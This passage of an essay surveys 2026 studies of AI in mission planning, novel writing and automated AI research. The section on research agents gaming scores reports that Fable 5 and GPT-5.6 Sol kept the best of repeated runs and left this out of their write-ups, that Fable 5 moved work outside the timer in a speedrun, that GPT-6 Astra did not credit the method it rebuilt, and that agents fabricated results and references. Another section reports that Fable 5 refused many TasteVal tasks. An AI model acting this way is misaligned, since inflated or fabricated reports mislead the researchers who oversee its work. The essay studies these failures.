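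The AI systems did worse when the geometry was complicated. One type of problem required pairs of photographs that could be combined into three-dimensional images. The best solver averaged 96.05 on these problems, and the best AI system averaged 68.91. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25, even though all its plans were feasible, because its photographs often could not be combined. Wang and colleagues add that the instructions were ambiguous in one respect, which explains some of the failures.

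Other researchers use AI to translate a planner's requirements into a form that a conventional solver can use. Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, turned written requirements into code for planning how one spacecraft approaches another, and report a high success rate. *PLUTO* (2026) describes an AI agent for the same kind of task. The solver can confirm that a trajectory meets the requirements in the code. As with a theorem stated in Lean, someone still has to check that the code matches what the planner meant.

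In all of these studies, people had already chosen the goal. *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report, predicts that AI will help earlier, by comparing mission concepts on cost, schedule and performance and by finding inconsistencies in large sets of requirements. These are only expectations, though finding inconsistencies seems within reach. Predicting costs would be harder because there are few missions as complex as Mars Sample Return to learn from.

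### Good parts and good plans

AI systems could become reliable at every checkable part and still produce a bad plan, because the parts affect one another. In Mars Sample Return, the number of sample tubes determined the size and mass of the container. The container determined the size of the rocket that would lift it off Mars, and the rocket determined the size of the lander. Repeated changes to the container caused delays and extra costs across the programme.

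Planners considered carrying 18 tubes instead of about 30. The mission would then have returned roughly 288 grams of material, but scientists wanted 500. A computer can calculate how much mass the smaller container would save throughout the mission, and AI could greatly speed up redesigning everything else to fit. Deciding whether the saving is worth the lost rock takes scientific judgement.

Comparing whole designs in simulation also requires a good simulator. Simulations of orbits are very accurate because they use well-tested physics and engineers have compared them with many flights. Engineers can't make that comparison for hardware that hasn't flown. The NASA Office of Inspector General lists nine things Mars Sample Return would have had to do for the first time, including launching a rocket from another planet. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had a faulty model of its thrusters,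 and a route tested only against that model would have looked safe. If an AI system trained on a simulator with such a fault, it could learn to produce plans that work only in the simulator.

Physical tests can reveal these faults, but they are expensive. The Mars Sample Return Independent Review Board found that the programme had funded only one test of the lander's parachute, the largest and most complex ever for a planetary mission. A parachute that fails 30% of the time would pass a single test 70% of the time. Engineers relying only on test results would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%. Simulations and experience with earlier parachutes reduce the number of tests needed, but only if the new parachute behaves like the old ones.

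The programme also had no plans for an integrated test of the orbiter catching the container, which one official compared to "catching a football in space". The full system's first attempt would have been in orbit around Mars, with the samples already in the container.

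## Writing a novel: when judges disagree about success

A novel is much quicker to judge than a Mars mission. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can finish a 100,000-word book in under seven hours, and an AI judge needs far less time. A writer can also redo a bad chapter. Learning to write a good novel is hard mainly because readers of the same book often disagree about whether it is good, and no measurement can show which of them is right.

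Sales, prizes and lasting reputation can each be used to measure quality, but they favour different books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, measured how much of a book's text consists of rare phrases that already occur in a handful of other books. The average was 37.2% for self-published bestsellers with no detected AI text and 19.1% for books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. A model rewarded for sales would therefore probably learn a different style from one rewarded for prizes. Using reputation also brings back the problem of delay, because it can take decades to form. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime and became a classic decades later.

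### Whose taste counts

Whether a model's prose earns a reward or a penalty can depend on who judges it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and graduates of leading American writing programmes each wrote up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author. A group of 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and a group of 516 college-educated general readers then compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them.

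The table shows how often each group thought the AI excerpt was better written. The first column is calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | AI given instructions and examples | AI trained on the author's complete works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | About 27% | 58% |
| General readers | About 57% | 70% |

Using the general readers' choices as a reward would have encouraged the first kind of AI prose, while using the writers' choices would have discouraged it. Collecting more votes would measure each group's average taste more precisely, but a developer would still have to choose which group to please.

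The general readers also disagreed among themselves. Their agreement score was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the writers, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both excerpts in a pair were equally popular, these scores would mean that two general readers agreed 54% of the time and two writers about 70%. The writers' judgments are therefore a clearer signal to learn from, though their shared training may also have given them shared prejudices.

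Training on an author's complete works reversed the writers' preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal from a similar comparison and suggests that the training removed the clichés and ornate language that had let experts recognise AI prose. The models, which included GPT-4o, were already old by late 2026. This training needed no judge because the model learned by imitating good examples, but a celebrated author had to develop the style first.

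### How developers score fiction

In testing, people often compare two stories and pick the better one. A chess-style rating system turns these votes into scores, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In training, the score usually comes from a reward model or an AI judge with a rubric.

The story-writing system in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a reward model that agrees with human judgements 68% of the time. If its errors were random, a model would need about eight times as many samples to learn from it as from a reward model that always matched those judgements. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) combines several reward models, each for a different aspect of a long text, and puts their scores on a common scale so that length and format do not outweigh writing quality.

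A published book can also be used to score a model's work automatically. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), a model receives information about a story so far and reasons about what should come next. Its reward depends on how much this reasoning helps predict the real next chapter. The score is precise and takes little compute, but like IdeaScientist's reward, it gives no credit for improving on the published work.

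### AI judges and expert prose

AI judges are fast, but they can prefer fluent model prose to expert writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the introduction, from a good published paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then compared the two versions and preferred the model's between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used rubrics a model had generated for each section, the model's version won every time.

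This is a failure only if the published sections really were better, as the researchers assumed. There is some reason to think they were right, because the rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They therefore rewarded a section that crammed in the whole paper and penalised human authors for leaving things out on purpose.

The proposed remedy is to search for criteria that score the experts' sections higher than the model's. One model writes rubrics from a set of instructions. A second model looks at cases where those rubrics scored the wrong version higher and rewrites the instructions. On papers held out from this process, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's. The new criteria gave more credit for choosing what belonged in a section.

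A search like this could just find ways to recognise human authors, so Li and colleagues applied the rubrics to papers of different quality. Human authors led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on the best-written papers but by 0.37 on the worst, which suggests that the rubrics at least partly measure quality.

The researchers then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. In the fiction experiment, the model read part of a story from a public-domain book and continued it from the middle of a scene. The rubrics came from comparisons with authors such as Pulitzer and Nobel winners. On a scale where the author's own continuation scores 10, training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2. The next best model, Claude 5 Opus, scored 6.8. In a blind comparison, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model's continuation to the untrained one's 19 times out of 20.

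That is a large improvement, but the score probably exaggerates it. Claude had not trained on these rubrics, and the human test was small and used a weak opponent. The trained model's average sentence also grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The rubric evidently did not capture this change, which a word count could detect. Adding a simple program that rewarded a closer match to the authors' sentence lengths, paragraphs and punctuation brought the average down to about 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

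The researchers ran only one round of training for stories, so they could have missed a problem similar to one they found with academic papers. In that experiment, the model scored 11.0 on the first rubric after one round, above the human level. But on a second rubric, designed to expose its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, lower than the untrained model's 10.4. Another round of training fixed the problem.

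Better criteria also need a capable judge. Even with the improved rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B ranked a model's stories above the human authors' stories. Training on Wikipedia articles raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, and Li and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to a judge that was too weak.

### Training a model to write longer stories

Motwani and colleagues improved short stories by having a model compare its own attempts. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) spent just under $500 training a model with 9 billion parameters to write longer ones. They bought 100 anthologies and had an AI system infer the prompts that might have produced 1,388 stories. None of the stories exceeded 4,000 words.

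For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and Gemini 3 Flash scored them with a rubric that added points for six strengths, such as pacing and depth of character, and deducted them for ten faults, such as clichés and over-explanation. The reward also fell if a story repeated itself or missed the requested length. The researchers added the published story to each group as an example to learn from, since it usually scored higher than the model's attempts.

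The researchers had to correct the reward along the way. Models trained to maximise the strengths wrote purple prose, so the researchers counted overwrought language as a fault. Shorter stories got inflated scores because they had fewer sentences in which to make mistakes, so the researchers reduced the reward for stories below the target length.

GPT-5.4 then judged stories written for 180 new prompts, using the same rubric. The maximum score was 108, and scores could fall below zero.

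| Writer | All lengths | Requests for 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Trained without the published stories | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| Trained with the published stories | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Published human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the AI judge's scores, and the published stories helped more with longer pieces. The trained model still fell well short of the human authors, and when asked for the longest pieces, it wrote only 72% of the words requested.

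Two people also compared the models' work on 60 prompts, some of which did not ask for fiction. With ties counted as half a win, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one 67.5% of the time. They preferred it to a model three times as large 51.2% of the time, which is effectively a tie. On a different set of prompts, Gemini's ratings implied that the trained model would beat that larger model about 68% of the time. Gemini had also supplied the training reward, so it may have overrated the kind of writing it had rewarded.

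Length also changed how frontier models' stories compared with people's. On requests for up to 4,000 words, GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average score of 76.9 and the published ones 68.1. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, it gave its own stories 59.5 and the published ones 71.4. If GPT-5.4 favoured its own writing, the real gap at the longer lengths would be larger than these scores show.

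### From a story to a novel

Even 12,000 words is only about an eighth of a typical novel. A longer book gives a writer more chances to forget what has already happened. If any two chapters can contradict each other, a story with 10 chapters has 45 pairs to keep consistent, and one with 40 chapters has 780.

Contradictions are one of the easier things to check in fiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counts them per 10,000 words and finds that most models make a considerable number, especially when they write a story from scratch. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended this test to stories of 100,000 words. When the AI judge read the whole story at once, the number of contradictions it reported per 10,000 words fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. This happened because the judge missed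 more of the errors, not because the writing improved, so a reward based on its count would have favoured longer stories.

Wan and Chen therefore told the judge to report only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, while using everything earlier as evidence. They also built a writing agent that keeps notes on the state of each character, important past events, and unresolved plot points, such as a clue that needs an explanation. The agent updates the notes after each chapter and can look up earlier passages.

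DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words when it wrote 10,000-word stories in one go, and 6.4 when it used the notes. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a plain running summary worked about as well as the notes. The agent's consistency and writing quality did not get noticeably worse as stories grew to 100,000 words. This suggests that better organisation can solve much of the coherence problem without further training.

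Consistency is only a small part of quality. A dull novel can be free of contradictions, and a dishonest narrator may contradict herself on purpose. Whether the ending justifies a slow opening depends on the whole book. But a single score for the whole book would bring back the problem of assigning credit, now among chapters.

### Votes, a quiz and book sales

Todd cites three signs that AI is improving quickly at creative writing. One is a fairly steady rise in ratings on Text Arena, a site where people compare models' writing side by side. This is good evidence that those voters prefer newer models' writing. But the ratings compare models with one another, so they do not measure how close any model is to a good novelist.

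The second sign is a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which readers chose between passages by AI and passages by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. SmarterX reports that 54% of more than 86,000 participants preferred the AI passages. With that many participants, random variation in the votes has little effect on the result, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages, and a different five might have given a different result.

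An AI system also chose the human passages and then wrote its own version of each. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that some of the chosen passages were not especially good and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. Rewriting an existing passage takes less invention than starting from nothing. FlowingData (2026) points out that short, isolated passages do not need sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to still favour human writers. The scores in *POLARIS* support that expectation, at least for the models it tested.

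Todd's third sign is that about 20% of books are more than a quarter AI-generated and account for about 10% of revenue. These figures match those in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, by Chakrabarty and colleagues. That paper covers only a sample of 14,419 genre-fiction ebooks, nearly all self-published, that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Books with more than 25% detected AI text made up 20% of the titles, 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue around their launch. On average, each earned about half as much as a book with no detected AI text.

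Readers are increasingly buying long fiction that contains a lot of AI text. Its share of sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful book earned $643,000.

These sales do not show that AI can write a good novel alone. A person may have planned the plot, rejected bad drafts and edited the rest, and a book could meet the 25% threshold even if a person wrote much of its text. None of the books had a disclosure about whether they contained AI text, which may have helped sales. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (University of Michigan, 2026) reports that people enjoy the same text less when they are told AI helped write it.

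The count of AI books is also uncertain. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that the accuracy of AI detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a later version of a detector that, in the 2025 experiment on imitating celebrated authors, caught 97% of the ordinary AI excerpts but only 3% of those from models trained on an author's works. The true share of AI text could therefore be higher.

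Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied a broader sample of Amazon ebooks and detected some AI text in more than half of those released in 2025. These books had fewer readers and lower star ratings than the others, though the gap in readership narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Just over a third of the gap remains when comparing books by the same author, so much of it reflects differences between writers who use AI and those who don't. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, which suits a study of consumer welfare but cannot distinguish a popular book from a good one.

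### Literary taste and scientific judgement

The experiments on fiction suggest that a model can acquire some taste without a verifier, by learning from work that experts admire. Li and colleagues propose their method as a template for other fields where nobody can check the answer. A developer could apply it to research by collecting respected proposals and searching for criteria that separate them from a model's own. The model might then learn to write proposals that experts like.

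Keeping a long story coherent is also useful practice for research. A research agent has to remember its assumptions and return to unanswered questions, much as a novelist has to return to an unexplained clue. But while a judge can find a contradiction in a novel by reading it, a researcher's notes can be consistent and still be wrong about the world.

Expert approval also matters differently in fiction and science. If a novel moves nearly everyone who reads it, no later experiment can show that they were mistaken. A scientific hypothesis can persuade every reviewer and still be false, or be true despite rejection by several journals, as with the idea that CRISPR was an immune system. Persuading reviewers is therefore not enough in science, but later results can eventually show where reviewers were wrong, and developers can train models on those corrections. Fiction offers no such corrections,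 so AI systems could become good at choosing experiments while remaining mediocre novelists.

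## Running an AI research project that ends in a score

Some AI research ends in a number that a computer can calculate, such as a program's speed, a model's error when it predicts text, or a model's score on a benchmark. In one contest, people try to train a neural network as fast as possible, on a single chip, to recognise the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset with 94% accuracy. The record was 1.98 seconds when Fulcrum had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 try to beat it (*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*).

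An AI system can practise this kind of research much as it practises programming. It can start each attempt from the same files, one chip can run thousands of two-second attempts in a day, and a program can score them all, so the task meets Karpathy's three conditions. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, a small independent project, uses such scores to train a 14-billion-parameter model. The model proposed changes to a script that trains a small language model, remote machines ran the changed script, and reinforcement learning favoured the changes that lowered the small model's error. Practice takes more computing as experiments get longer, and nobody can repeat a months-long training run thousands of times.

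### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research taste: how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from their results once someone has set the problem. Its eight tasks include choosing training data, adjusting trained models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one that they did not use.

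In that task, a researcher chooses 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error when it predicts good-quality text in each language. The pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and all nine languages count equally in the score, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the scarce text and how strictly to filter the rest.

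TasteVal separates this kind of judgement from programming skill. The model under test only describes experiments in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results without interpreting them. AI monitors check that neither agent does the other's job. The model sees its score on one dataset, but its final result depends on a second dataset that it never sees. Each run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

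Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budgets and coding agent as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, made six attempts at each task. A model's average attempt is compared with the best human one, which makes the baseline fairly demanding.

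The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing hours the expert needed ÷ computing hours the model needed, for the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the weaker one's final score. If the expert finishes with that score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes with it after 40 hours and the expert reached it after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn then take a geometric mean over attempts and tasks, so that a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1.

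This comparison works badly when a model is much weaker or stronger than the expert. All models that never reach the expert's first score get the same multiplier, however weak they are, and a model that passes the expert's best score gets no credit for going further. TasteVal therefore compares each model with one of three references (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0), choosing the closest in release date, and converts the result into expert units.

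### What TasteVal found

The table shows selected results. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's score.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
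| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best experts. Its interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and their results varied greatly, but it lies entirely above 1. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, most of which was presumably salary.

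The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in trend. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the final score rose by 63%.

Both trends can hold because research on a fixed problem usually has diminishing returns. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on small improvements, a model with slightly better ideas can reach the same score in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead. The compute multiplier is the better guide to how much computing time a model would save, and the final score to how much further it could get. The leading models' final scores are only modestly better than the experts'.

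The models and the experts also worked differently. The strongest experts started by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom gave up on an idea partway through.

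More thinking between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It began to predict results and to set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its computing efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement.

In a separate test, models tried to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. A researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the previous score again and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If progress continues at the same steady pace, models will not close 90% of the gap until about October 2030.

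### What a fixed problem leaves out

One objection to benchmarks like this is that they measure how well a model can improve a number someone else chose. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about such evaluations in general, argues that they cover only narrow, verifiable tasks and leave out the backtracking and unusual approaches that open-ended research often needs. It predicts that agents will progress quickly wherever there is a verifiable signal, such as the speed of an existing system, but that this probably won't lead to explosive progress in AI as a whole.

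Jaffe and Sherburn accept part of this criticism. They had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Weaker runs mostly tuned existing recipes, and stronger ones mostly combined published methods. None of the submissions, and none of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, contained a major component that was new to the literature. But the experts invented nothing either, with 20% of their submissions tuning existing recipes, 72% combining published methods and 8% altering a published component. These tasks probably did not need invention, so they can't show whether models are worse at it than people.

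Jaffe and Sherburn tested the objection more directly by hiding all scores from the model while it worked on four of the tasks. They told it that its work would be scored on hidden data, but not how. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5, an older model, fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also still see their scores, so these figures understate how well the models would compare with people facing the same difficulty. Still, the test isolates the property in question unusually well because the problem and the budget stayed the same. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those results often predicted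 the real score poorly. Some of the improvement between the two models therefore came from building a better substitute for the score.

Even this version left the choice of problem to people. *TastyBench* (2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal measures only tactical taste. Models looked weaker at a task closer to strategic taste. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about pairs of research proposals only 60% of the time.

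Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, in which better research taste speeds up AI progress. The estimated chance that improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The new forecast assumes that models are getting better at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments. TasteVal provides no evidence about that, and if problem choice is improving more slowly, the forecast date is too early.

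### Rediscovering a hidden method

InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, comes closer to a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The task was to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The target was the improvement achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The two main models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

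Each model received 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), 75 times TasteVal's budget per run. It started from an already strong method and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyse them and decide when to stop.

Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

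Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. They no longer had to invent the method, so their runs are better evidence of how well they execute ideas than of how well they come up with them. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention the technique in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, and the change it then presented as its main innovation contributed little. In another run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

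Even models that write code very well apparently found it hard to turn a method they already knew into a working improvement, so a lack of ideas was probably not the only obstacle. A new technique can fail because of a coding error, poor settings or bad luck, and the researcher has to work out which before deciding whether to continue. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work, which suggests that it misread its negative results. But the models may have remembered the paper describing the method without knowing all its details, and the instruction to produce something new may have discouraged them from copying it faithfully.

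### How both results can be true

The two studies tested partly different models. Jaffe and Sherburn also found GPT-5.6 Sol weaker than the best experts, with a multiplier of 0.59, and did not test Fable 5 because it refused too many of the tasks. The choice of models cannot fully explain the studies' different results, because GPT-6 Astra has a multiplier of 1.60 on TasteVal but fell short of SDPO even when it apparently knew the method.

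The starting points matter more. TasteVal measures progress from a deliberately weak solution, so a model can do very well by choosing and combining published methods. InnovationEval starts from a strong method that already includes many of the easy improvements, so matching SDPO requires something new, or at least something the starting method lacks. A model excellent at finding and adapting known ideas could beat experts on TasteVal and achieve almost nothing on InnovationEval.

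TasteVal also gives clearer feedback. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little random variation. In InnovationEval, scores varied enough between runs for a useless method to look better by chance.

Separating research from coding does not seem to explain the models' success on TasteVal. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when a separate agent wrote the code. However, this result on 40-hour projects does not show that one model could do both jobs well on a project 75 times as large.

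The human comparisons differ too. TasteVal's experts did not know the answer and had the same 40 hours as the models. SDPO is a published success, and there is no record of how many researchers tried to improve post-training around the same time and failed. If only one project in ten produces such a large gain, a typical team would also have fallen short of it. A better comparison would give researchers the same starting method and 3,000 GPU-hours.

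InnovationEval is therefore good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a major improvement, but weaker evidence that they are worse than a typical research team. It also covers only one paper. Together with TasteVal, it suggests that models are now very efficient at well-defined optimisation but not yet dependable at projects that produce new methods.

### When research agents game the score

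Both main models in InnovationEval reported inflated results. After struggling to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Owen and Bye quote Fable 5 describing its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

Suppose a method has no effect and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which could easily be mistaken for a small discovery. Running the method again several times and averaging the new scores guards against this, but someone has to know to do it and pay for the extra computing.

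The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models' reasoning had drawn on. Most of the individual statements were true, but together they would have misled a reader, so researchers had to check each result themselves.

The CIFAR-10 contest has a much simpler goal, but Fable 5 gamed that too. Its program's training time appeared to fall by 22.0% during the contest, but the real improvement was 7.6% when Fulcrum removed the changes that only affected the measurement and ran the program 200 times. Fable had moved some of the preparation to before the clock started and added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool down. In other runs, it resubmitted essentially the same program to try to get a faster machine. It often used tricks like these after it had finished its legitimate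 work and the software prompted it to keep improving.

The 7.6% was still a new record. Fable's advantage here came partly from testing a known idea that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered but never tried. Fable trained on shrunken images first and switched to full-sized ones later, a method common in contests with larger photographs but absent from the published CIFAR-10 records. In one run, Opus wrongly believed that the fastest existing programs already used this method.

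Reward hacking was rare in TasteVal. An AI auditor checked every submission, people confirmed the cases it flagged, and none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra broke the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit their precautions. They spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task, had people and AI systems try to break it, and kept the final test data hidden. Good design can evidently prevent most cheating on a small, well-understood task. This is harder on a larger project because there are more ways to raise the score without doing useful work.

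### What peer review can verify

Many research projects end in a paper, which reviewers judge. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) used peer review to test The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs computational experiments and writes the paper. They submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which would probably have been enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned.

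That was a milestone, but the bar was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked out the system's most promising work at each stage. Yamada and colleagues themselves judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The models behind the system were old by late 2026.

Reviewers who see only a paper can judge whether its argument is plausible and its methods are suitable, but they usually can't tell whether the experiments happened as described. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Its system, ResearchArena, had three AI agents write 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics, with little guidance. An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave those from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an average score of 5.45, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to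 ICLR.

When reviewing agents could also inspect the code and logs, scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points, depending on which agent had written the paper. Two of the researchers also examined every paper and its files. The table shows the problems they found.

| Agent | Results that did not match the files | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% of papers | 8% of papers |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% |
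| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% |

None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Even Codex's papers, which were mostly honest, tended to rely on experiments too small to support much of a conclusion.

The reviewer that read only the papers was also poor at judging human work. Human reviewers had scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones on average, while the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Training a model to score well with this reviewer would give it little reward for better research and some reward for making up good results. Access to the files makes many fabrications easy to catch, because reported numbers can be checked against the saved output, but it does not show whether the experiment was worth running.

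Reviewers who know the problem well can judge more than that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' answers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers knew that the work came from AI and may have preferred their own approaches, but they identified specific errors. For example, one agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. The agents also proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor data. The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems during the project, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

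## Choosing research questions and judging ideas

The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested did badly even though people had given them the research questions. Choosing a question is harder to check than answering one. Repeating the work often exposes errors in an answer, but a poor question can lead to years of correct results that nobody needs.

Suppose a laboratory receives 100 proposals and can fund only ten. Two years later, four of the ten have produced something useful. The laboratory has learned nothing about the 90 it rejected, so it can't tell whether it chose better than a lottery would have. It may also have misjudged some of the six failures, since a good idea can fail when it is tested badly. A model trained on these records would learn only from ideas the laboratory's experts approved, and the records couldn't correct it where the experts had rejected good ideas.

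Researchers have tried using citations or publication in a good journal as a score, but these come late and partly measure popularity. Baig and colleagues argue that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Any test of research taste therefore depends on how far experts agree.

How experts rate a model's research ideas depends partly on what they are shown. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on automating AI safety research, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model, passed the research brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses. But the interviewer judges how promising the ideas sound, without anyone having to carry them out. The essay also warns that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste could still become the bottleneck.

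### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its widely cited measurements on 20 November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research and that, according to its full title, "are getting harder to measure".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method behind the older measurements. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

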